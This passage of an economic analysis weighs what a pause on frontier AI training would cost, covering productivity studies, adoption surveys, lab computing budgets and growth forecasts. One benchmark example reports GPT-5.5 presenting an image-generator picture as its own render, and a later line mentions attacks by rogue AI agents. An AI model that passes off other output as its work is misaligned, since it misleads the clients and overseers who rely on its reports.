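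Surveys cover more industries but depend on managers' impressions. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the nearly 6,000 firms, 69 percent used AI, but about nine in ten executives had noticed no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years, according to Kommersant.

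American executives later sounded more positive. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), they reported gains and expected larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. METR's programmers had also overestimated their gains from AI. The executives' gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from lower costs. If a firm sells more because AI helps it win customers from a competitor, its own productivity rises but the country's may not.

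Company profits show a similar pattern. In the consulting firm McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. Yet only 37 percent of organizations reported that AI had added anything to their operating profit, according to ITPro. Profit can understate the gain to the economy, because competition can force a company to pass its savings on to customers through lower prices. But that explanation requires prices to fall, and software prices have risen.

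### The national figures

If AI is already raising productivity, the gains should appear first in the industries that use it most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since the arrival of generative AI, output per hour in that sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. This is the best sign so far of a gain beyond single tasks. But the growth could also come from AI labs' own sales, which now make up a noticeable part of the software industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues. A lab with few employees and fast-growing revenue raises the sector's output per hour even if its customers gain nothing from the product.

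Economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the U.S. national accounts, tested the link between AI and productivity across industries in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Using their main model, they found that AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs firms need, but the results were less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

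Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve judged that AI's effects on productivity growth across the economy "appear to be small so far", and attributed the recent rise in growth mostly to factors that predate generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, but later figures don't contradict their conclusion. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter. The 3.6 percent in the title is the annual rate for that quarter alone, and quarterly rates swing widely.

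US productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT appeared. Growth was 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, so it has slowed while the use of AI has spread. Something else, such as higher energy prices, may have hidden a gain from AI, but these figures are not evidence of one.

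Productivity growth rose from about 1.3 percent a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4 percent since 2022. Optimists see this as an early gain from new technology, but according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the pattern across industries does not fit that explanation well.

Hourly compensation, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 1.0 percent over the year, less than half as much as productivity, which is consistent with the fall in labor's share of income.

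### Where the gains go

Rinehart (2026), who argued against the 2023 pause letter, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that gains on tasks do not automatically become measurable gains in productivity or wages. Several reasons for this can apply at once.

AI helps with only some tasks. If a task takes up a share *s* of all working time, and AI makes people *k* times as fast at it, total time falls by *s* × (1 − 1/*k*). For example, if AI makes people 25 percent faster at tasks that fill 5 percent of working hours, it saves 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent of all hours. Spread over three years, that adds about a third of a percentage point to growth each year, which is too little to notice when growth can change by almost a point from one year to the next. This is why the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects modest gains even though he accepts that AI helps with the tasks it suits.

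The time AI saves may also not lead to more output. In the study of AI scribes, a clinician with 32 hours of appointments a week would save about 54 minutes. If a visit takes 20 minutes, half an extra visit would use only ten of those minutes. The rest may go to a shorter evening of paperwork or a less hurried conversation. Doctors and patients benefit from both, but neither adds much to GDP. Some estimates of AI's effect on the economy assume that workers use all the time they save productively, as The Economist points out in *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

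When AI speeds up one task, a bottleneck in another can offset the gain, as it did at the software firms. If writing code takes 30 percent of the time spent on a new feature and AI doubles the speed, the firm saves 15 percent of the total. If reviewing takes 20 percent of the time and AI makes it take 50 percent longer, the net saving falls to 5 percent. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the firm could save no more than 30 percent unless the other steps also became faster.

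Poor AI-made work can also take up colleagues' time. In a survey of 1,150 American employees that Kommersant cites, 40 percent had received such work from someone else in the past month, and they estimated that each case took them almost two hours to sort out. The survey did not measure how much time the senders had saved, so it can't be used to calculate a net loss. But a trial that stops timing when the first draft is ready leaves out this extra work, so it will overstate the benefit.

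Finally, official statistics may miss part of the gain. When staff spend months redesigning their work around AI, the accounts mostly treat their wages as a current cost, even though the work has lasting value, so measured productivity at first looks worse than it is. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the American economy was growing with very little hiring, which would normally mean rising productivity, yet measured productivity growth had slowed. It suggested that AI might explain the discrepancy. The size of the measurement error is hard to estimate, but it would have to be large to hide a productivity boom.

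### The case for a delayed rise

Many economists think the gains will come later. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth roughly doubled from the mid-1990s and stayed high for about a decade.

Electricity took longer to raise productivity. The historian Paul David showed that factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. Big gains came in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, when factories gave each machine its own motor and arranged the floor to suit the work. Joël Blit of the University of Waterloo makes the same point about the internet in Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada’s GDP*. Barnes & Noble used it to keep better track of its stock, he says,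 while Amazon used it to reinvent bookselling. Blit expects AI to raise productivity significantly once companies have retrained people and redesigned their work.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish inventions whose boost to growth fades once everyone has them from two kinds whose boost lasts. General-purpose technologies spread widely, prompt further inventions and keep improving, and inventions in the method of invention make research more efficient. Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence that generative AI belongs with the inventions whose boost lasts. Carollo and colleagues, despite their cautious reading of current data, also expect large and persistent gains.

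The two versions of this argument have different consequences for a pause. Factory owners in 1900 already had motors and needed a better way to arrange their factories. If companies using AI are in that position, they could keep reorganizing while training stopped, and a pause would cause little delay. In Baily and colleagues' account, continual improvement in the technology helps keep growth high, and a pause would interrupt that improvement.

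Electricity and computers are also examples that people remember because they eventually raised productivity. A delay could explain almost any disappointing figure, so those who expect productivity to rise later need to say what evidence would count against that view. Daly (2026) argues in *The AI Moment?* that because transformations take time, policymakers must look for early indicators in both economic data and businesses.

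Company records could provide the clearest test of whether AI's productivity gains are slow to arrive or just small. If they are slow, a firm's finished output should keep rising in the second and third years after it adopts AI, and firms that have redesigned their work should pull ahead of those that only bought the tools. If they are small, output should level off early in both groups. Chen and Stratton's method could distinguish the two with a few more years of data, especially if the data recorded which firms had changed how they review code. A rise in productivity that spread from the information sector to banks, law firms and hospitals would also suggest that gains arrive slowly, provided it continued when AI companies' own sales were excluded.

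Labor productivity alone could mislead, because it rises whenever workers have more equipment, and the country is installing a lot of it. Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor and capital do not explain, is a better measure. But a small gain would take a long time to show up in any national figure. If annual growth typically varies by about one percentage point around its average, a lasting increase of one point would stand out after about four years, while an increase of a third of a point would take more than thirty.

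## Whether the gains depend on newer models

Even if AI eventually raises productivity a great deal, a pause on training would postpone only the gains that today's models cannot deliver. The cost of a pause therefore depends on *f*, the share of AI's gains that require newer models.

The benefits people already get from generative AI do not depend on newer models, so a pause would leave all of them in place. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year in consumer surplus from generative AI, which is the difference between what the tools are worth to them and what they pay. That is equal to about half a percent of GDP, though GDP does not count it.

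The share also changes with each release. When a new model can do a job that the last one could not, firms can get that gain by adopting a model already on sale, so *f* falls. For any given total gain, a pause in 2026 would therefore hold back less than the one proposed in 2023. No official statistic measures *f*, and the evidence for either a low or a high value is indirect.

### How little most firms use AI

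The U.S. Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between 17 and 20 percent were using AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and that between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using it within six months. Large firms are more likely to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on the same survey, found that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share in the Census survey had reached a quarter.

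Firms seem to predict their own AI use accurately. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent said they would use AI within six months, and by the end of June actual use had reached that level, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The jump since then is partly due to a change in the survey question. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, not only in producing goods or services. If adoption rises by about four percentage points every six months, as firms expected in early 2026, going from a quarter of businesses to three-quarters will take about six years.

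AI use can also be very light. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that more than half of firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee on AI in 2026, less than the $240 annual cost of a $20 monthly subscription. The top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800 per employee.

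The gap in spending is much wider. Ramp, which handles card and invoice payments for businesses, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that its median customer spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October. The top 1 percent spent $10,200, or 625 times as much, and supplied 80 percent of the money that businesses paid to OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearly 57 percent of Ramp's customers paid for AI that month, more than twice the Census share, so even its median customer probably spends more on AI than the typical American firm.

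This is the best evidence for a low share, because a firm that has not yet worked out how to use current models will gain little from the next one. The top 1 percent of spenders, largely venture-funded companies in technology, finance and technical services, show that existing models can do far more work than the typical firm gives them, though most firms will never need to spend that much.

Firms may also be slow to adopt AI because the models aren't good enough for their work, which would suggest that the gains do depend on newer models. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) noted that adoption had climbed fast earlier that year, when models improved sharply, and stalled at 45 percent of Ramp's customers once the effect of those improvements faded. A year later it had risen by about twelve percentage points. The timing doesn't prove that better models caused the climb, because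 publicity and falling prices came with them.

### Which models customers pay for

Labs charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, frontier models such as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol handled 45 percent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought in early September, down from a peak of 53 percent in August. Most of the growth in volume came from cheaper models. Some businesses had made a cheaper model the default for all staff because it did the work well enough.

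Fable 5 is the clearest case of customers declining to pay for more capability. When Anthropic released it in the summer of 2026, it was the strongest model on the market, and at roughly $10 per million tokens it cost twice as much as OpenAI's Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that a month later Fable 5 made up 6 percent of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought and 11.4 percent of their spending with the company. On OpenRouter, where developers can choose among many companies' models, 84 percent of tokens went to models that were not state of the art. The investor Tunguz (2026) estimates that the six most popular gave about 77 percent of frontier performance at 2.5 percent of Fable 5's price.

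Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, expects companies to keep adopting AI even if no newer models arrive, according to PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*.

Spending gives a different picture from token counts, with frontier models taking 69.5 percent of what Ramp's customers spent on tokens in October. Customers pay more for hard tasks, and the price is at least a rough sign of what a task is worth to them. Even among businesses on platforms that offer cheaper open models, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic in June, according to Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Anthropic advises customers to use the cheaper Opus 5.5 for daily work and Fable 5.2 as an adviser on harder problems, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*.

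Buyers also react quickly when one lab's models fall behind. Anthropic's revenue grew about two and a half times between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only 45 percent in the third. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, several of the company's releases had disappointed users while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. This is good evidence of what a lab would lose by pausing alone, but much weaker evidence about a pause that binds every lab, since customers would then have no better model to switch to.

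In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support made up 13.3 percent, up from 0.8 percent in June, and Ramp expects that kind of work to rely on faster, cheaper models. If AI spreads mainly through uses like customer support, *f* will be lower for the economy than it now is for software companies.

### Work that older models could not do

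Benchmarks give the best evidence that a high share of the gains depends on newer models. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and a paid professional's finished work. An AI agent attempts the whole project, and human judges decide whether its result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects.

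By the summer of 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In one project the client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier attempts but had crude prongs that no jeweler would accept. In another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was supposed to render a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model, but it built a malformed model and passed off a picture from an image generator as the render. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

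Small improvements in reliability can matter more than they appear to. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, checking an AI agent's result takes one hour, and the person has to start from scratch whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, it saves 10*p* − 1 hours on average, ignoring its fees.

| Agent | Success rate | Average hours saved per project |
|---|---|---|
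| Best in October 2025 | 2.5% | −0.75 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 0.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 3.1 |
| Imagined later model | 80% | 7.0 |

The October 2025 agent wasted people's time. On these assumptions, all the time that Fable 5.2 now saves on such projects depended on newer models than that one, so *f* would have been 100 percent for a pause begun that month. If models will eventually reach 80 percent, today's can already save 3.1 of the 7 hours, and *f* is now about 55 percent.

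The index exaggerates the role of the models in two ways. First, part of the rise came from better tools around them. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticizes drafts until it approves one. It also raised the budget for each project from $50 to $150 for Fable 5, because that model costs more to run. Engineers could keep improving these tools during a pause. Second, the scoring is all or nothing. A floor plan that is nearly right counts as a failure, though an architect might finish it in an hour.

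The evidence from studies of people working with AI is mixed. A newer model brought a large gain in METR's pilot, but each year of progress brought only a modest gain in Merali's trial of office tasks.

### Cheaper versions of the same ability

Firms that never buy the newest model may still gain from it if research at the frontier makes older abilities cheaper. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Other estimates vary with the test and the score, and those cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

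How much of the savings would continue during a pause depends on where they come from. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that better hardware cuts the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 1.3 each year, and better algorithms by a further factor of about 3. Hardware would keep improving during any pause on training, but by itself it would cut costs by about 23 percent a year, compared with about 75 percent for the two together.

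Whether the algorithms would keep improving during a pause depends on how lawmakers write it. A ban on models more capable than today's would still let a lab train a small model to match a large one. The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid this if the training used enough computing to reach the bill's threshold.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, which describes the Epoch report, the price of a capability falls by about 66 percent a quarter when it first appears and by 32 percent a quarter after two years. Competition is one plausible reason the early decline is faster, since the first lab to offer an ability can charge a premium until others match it. That premium would still disappear during a pause that let other labs train up to the leader's level, but a pause that froze every lab at its current level could let the leader keep its price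 high for longer.

Customers often get the savings through a new release. Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A pause that stopped such releases would therefore deny savings even to firms that don't need more capable models.

### How labs divide their computing

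The labs' spending shows what their managers expect from better models. Epoch AI compiled 2025 figures from press reports about Anthropic and from the prospectuses of two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic has since published figures for the first half of 2026 in its own prospectus.

| Lab and period | Computing for training and research | Computing to serve customers | Research dollars per serving dollar |
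|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion, including internal use | $2.38 billion | 2.5 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 |

Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available computing capacity, yet it spent about two-thirds of its computing budget on research, training and its own staff's use. Its managers evidently think the next model is worth more to the company than serving more customers with the current one.

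That doesn't mean the next model is worth more to the economy. According to thezvi, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it got AI to speed up the development of better AI. So part of the research budget goes to keeping customers whom another lab would serve nearly as well. A lab can rationally spend billions on this even if *f* is fairly low.

If Anthropic moved all its research computing to customers during a pause, it could serve roughly three and a half times as much demand. Prices would probably fall, and firms that had been rationing their use could use more. An estimate based on *f* alone leaves out these gains, which a pause would bring forward while postponing others. But labs would keep some machines for research, because a pause on large training runs might still allow the small experiments that Carollo and colleagues say make up much of this work.

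### Would investors build for existing models?

For the next year or two, contracts would keep much of the construction going. Tom's Hardware puts the total value of Anthropic's deals for computing capacity at roughly $800 billion, with some running until 2036. The company must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreed minimums even if it doesn't use the machines. The main exception is a deal with SpaceX's AI business for up to $120.5 billion, which Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027.

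Anthropic would also need a great deal of growth to pay for its contracts. The five largest would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity arrives, while the company's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $67 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by more than half just to cover those payments. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a shortfall for some time.

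Selling existing models is profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. A pause would remove much of its largest expense, but its revenue might be harder to grow. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that Ramp customers' spending on tokens barely grew for two months, even though they used more tokens, because prices were falling. Labs were still releasing better models during those months.

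Investors could therefore keep earning money from most of the data centers that labs have already rented, but they would have much less reason to sign new contracts. Federal Reserve staff attribute the boom to both current and expected future demand, and nobody has published a reliable split between the two. A lender might still finance a new site if it expects firms to keep adopting existing models for years, but not if it is counting on AI that can replace whole teams of workers.

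### A low share and a high one

Suppose AI will add 4 percent to GDP evenly over ten years, or 0.4 points a year. A one-year pause would then delay by a year only the part of the gain that depends on newer models.

If newer models account for 20 percent of each year's gain, or 0.08 points, the pause leaves GDP 0.08 percent lower than it would have been in each of the ten years, and after that GDP catches up. The total loss is 0.8 percent of one year's GDP. If the share is 80 percent, GDP is 0.32 percent lower each year and the total loss is 3.2 percent. Even then, the shortfall in any one year equals about seven weeks of ordinary American growth.

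For a short pause, the evidence on usage supports the low figure across most of the economy, where firms still have years of adoption ahead of them. The higher figure is more plausible for software and remote professional work, which would bear most of the loss.

The loss could be smaller than calculated here, because the freed machines would serve more customers and labs might recover part of the lost year by training with better chips and methods developed during the pause. The loss would be larger if better models also sped up research, because AI could then raise the growth rate itself, and GDP might never return to the path it would have followed without the pause.

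## Forecasts of long-run growth and the price of a delay

The claim that a pause would forgo large economic gains relies on a forecast of how much AI will raise growth. These forecasts range from 0.07 extra percentage points a year to an economy that doubles every year, a difference of more than a thousandfold. The estimated price of a delay depends even more on the choice of forecast than on the frontier-dependent share.

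### From 2 percent to 15

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise people to first ask how much richer a country will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. A country must grow by 4.7 percent a year to become twice as rich in that time, and by 16.6 percent a year to become ten times as rich. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. At that rate, a country gets about 35 percent richer in 15 years.

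Amodei said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year, which would make the country four to eight times as rich in 15 years. Others from the labs have suggested even faster growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of 30 percent or more, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s.

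Anthropic has published a model of what would have to happen for growth to reach Amodei's range. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) treat the economy as a large collection of tasks and ask what share of the work AI will be able to affect in 2030, how much of that work people will use it for, and how much more productive it will make them. They give no probabilities for their scenarios.

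| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 60 percent of the work it can affect in 2030, up from 10 percent in mid-2026. That would be a very fast rise, given how slowly firms have adopted AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, adds that the scenario would probably need AI that improves itself. Some of the economists who reviewed the model considered it a thought experiment. Others thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress, and Korinek and colleagues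 agree that their figure for this effect is probably a lower bound, so 15 percent is not an upper limit.

Moll and Imas think that growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years is "extremely unlikely" and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. They don't doubt the technology. Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, and both expect capabilities to explode. But they argue that double-digit growth needs five things to happen together:

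1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap.
3. Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks carried out with AI do not destroy much value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

Anthropic's model assumes the third condition holds. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the model calculates what the economy could produce, but not whether anyone could buy it. The writer Martin Ford, whom Imas discusses in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, argues that mass automation must eventually cause decline, because the people who lose their wages are also the customers. On the fourth condition, Nolan suggests that this year's attacks by rogue AI agents may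 already have reduced trust in the industry. If so, safety work supports growth, and having fewer such incidents would offset part of the cost of a delay.

Moll has bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that he and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rises by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump can't win the bet. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. The stakes of five people are weak evidence of how likely that growth is, and the winnings would be worth less to people whom an explosive boom had already made rich.

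The best-known low estimate is Daron Acemoglu's. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would change within ten years, a little under 5 percent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 15 percent. That gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 points a year, the figure quoted in Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*. Anthropic's modest scenario also reaches 0.7 percent by 2030. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) compares AI with earlier technological revolutions and estimates a boost of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's annual figure. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two higher forecasts from 2023, 1.5 extra points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

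Goldman Sachs has since become more cautious, at least about total growth. According to Faster, Please!, by April 2026 the bank expected the economy to grow by just over 2 percent a year for the next decade, which leaves little room for 1.5 extra points unless other sources of growth slow down. The Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office projected less than 2 percent. Nolan reports that in July Acemoglu and more than 200 other people, including economists and executives, signed an open letter calling for research and guardrails before AI drives a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution." His signature isn't a new forecast, since someone can expect small gains this decade and still want governments to prepare for large ones.

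### The tasks AI cannot do

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to a mechanism economists call weak links or bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates it with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, however well the rest of the shuttle worked. The post also cites Jones's observation that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody who uses one is 100 million times more productive.

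The calculation depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people switch from expensive tasks to cheap ones. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. If one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, people then use only about 5 percent more of it, so they spend less on it in total and more on whatever is still expensive. If AI made free the tasks that now account for a fraction *s* of spending, and the workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*)², leaving aside new investment.

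If AI did 30 percent of tasks for free, output would roughly double. At 50 percent, output would quadruple, but further improvements in the AI's ability to do those tasks would not raise it any more. This limit disappears if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is greater than 1, because people can keep buying more of the cheap tasks in place of the expensive ones. Published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1.

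Weak links limit how far output can rise, but growth also depends on how fast it rises. A fourfold rise takes growth of 9.7 percent a year over 15 years, or 4.7 percent a year over 30. The formula also implies that each further increase in the share of tasks automated raises output more than the one before. Going from 80 to 90 percent would by itself quadruple output. A delay therefore loses little output while many weak links remain, and more as AI approaches the last of them.

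Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, measured how weak links have worked in the past and found that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gains from automation come mainly from moving tasks from people, whose productivity grows slowly, to machines, whose productivity grows quickly. According to Coey, Jones and Tonetti calculate that output would be about 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be noticeable some time after 2100. But their results depend heavily on how quickly AI takes over tasks. In their fastest case, where progress everywhere is as rapid as in computer chips, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, mostly because he thinks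 automation will come sooner.

The case for explosive growth starts from companies' ability to copy AI workers. Normally, a country that builds more machines eventually runs short of people to use them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that if AI could broadly replace human labor, extra output could pay for more AI workers, who would produce still more output, and growth could plausibly rise about tenfold. They considered nine objections, including bottlenecks, and found that none decisively ruled this out. In a later simulation, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth could pass 20 percent a year once AI had automated 30 percent of tasks, though its creators consider the default settings too aggressive. At 20 percent a year, an economy doubles in about four years. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, one doubling would use up the whole gain from automating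 30 percent of them, and growth could continue at that speed only if AI kept taking over more tasks.

Some weak links may remain no matter how good AI becomes. Imas told Patel, in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that people will keep valuing some services partly because a human provides them. If AI made everything else nearly free, a growing share of spending would go to workers such as live performers, whose productivity hardly changes.

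Nobody has settled the value of σ or shown which tasks AI will remain unable to do, but the evidence so far favors the weak-links account. The software firms in Chen and Stratton's study produced far more code but finished few additional projects, and human review was one weak link.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys of economists mostly cover whether AI will help, and seldom by how much. The *Financial Times* surveyed 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe. udn's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業* reports that 54 percent expected AI to markedly raise growth and productivity in many or nearly all members of the G20 group of large economies over the next ten years. The question was about how widely the gains would spread. Several respondents stressed that countries can benefit by adopting AI without developing it, which is consistent with a fairly low frontier-dependent share.

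The World Economic Forum surveyed chief economists between August 4 and 20, 2026. According to Gulf News' *97% economist expect AI adoption to rise*, 97 percent expected more firms and people to adopt AI over the following year, and 69 percent expected meaningful productivity gains. Seventy-eight percent thought data center investment would contribute significantly to global growth, but 61 percent expected no meaningful job creation from it.

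The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that roughly four in five people in every group expected little to have changed by the end of 2030. But *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026) found that technologists and economists remained far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground, and suggested that their starting beliefs differ more than their beliefs about AI. Both findings can be true because people may agree on the most likely outcome but disagree about the chance of an extreme one, and extreme outcomes account for most of the expected cost of a delay.

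Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their own work by then, and the figure among American workers was 28 percent.

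The researchers estimated GDP growth by entering people's survey answers into Anthropic's model, rather than asking them to forecast it. The median adult's answers produced growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median employee's produced 17.1 percent (IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查：大多数员工相信到 2030 年 AI 能完成至少八成工作*). Beliefs about how much time AI saves account for more of that gap than anything else, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff and 26 percent of the public said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI.

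People also misjudge how much time AI saves them, as METR's first trial of programmers showed. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argues that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the rest of the economy in using AI, so its staff are seeing what others will see later. Moll and Imas suspect that insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings. Anthropic's staff write software and have generous AI budgets and access to unreleased models. Few nurses or builders work under these conditions, and the weak links are in their work.

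### What a year's delay would cost

Suppose AI adds *x* percentage points to annual growth for *N* years, after which growth returns to 2 percent. If a pause delays this by a year, the economy is roughly *x* percent smaller in each of those *N* years than it would have been. The gap closes the following year, when the delayed economy has its last year of fast growth and the other has returned to 2 percent.

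American GDP is about $33 trillion. If *x* is 1 and *N* is 10, the loss starts at $330 billion a year and totals $3.8 trillion over the decade. If *x* is 10, it starts at $3.3 trillion a year, reaches $9.2 trillion in the tenth year and totals $58 trillion. The table multiplies totals like these by the frontier-dependent share. It uses today's prices and counts a dollar lost in ten years the same as a dollar lost now.

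| Extra growth a year for ten years | Close to the forecast of | All gains need newer models | 80% do | 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 point | Acemoglu | $0.25 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $0.05 trillion |
| 1 point | Aghion and Bunel | $3.8 trillion | $3.0 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 2.5 points | Moll and Imas | $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2 trillion |
| 10 points | Amodei | $58 trillion | $46 trillion | $12 trillion |

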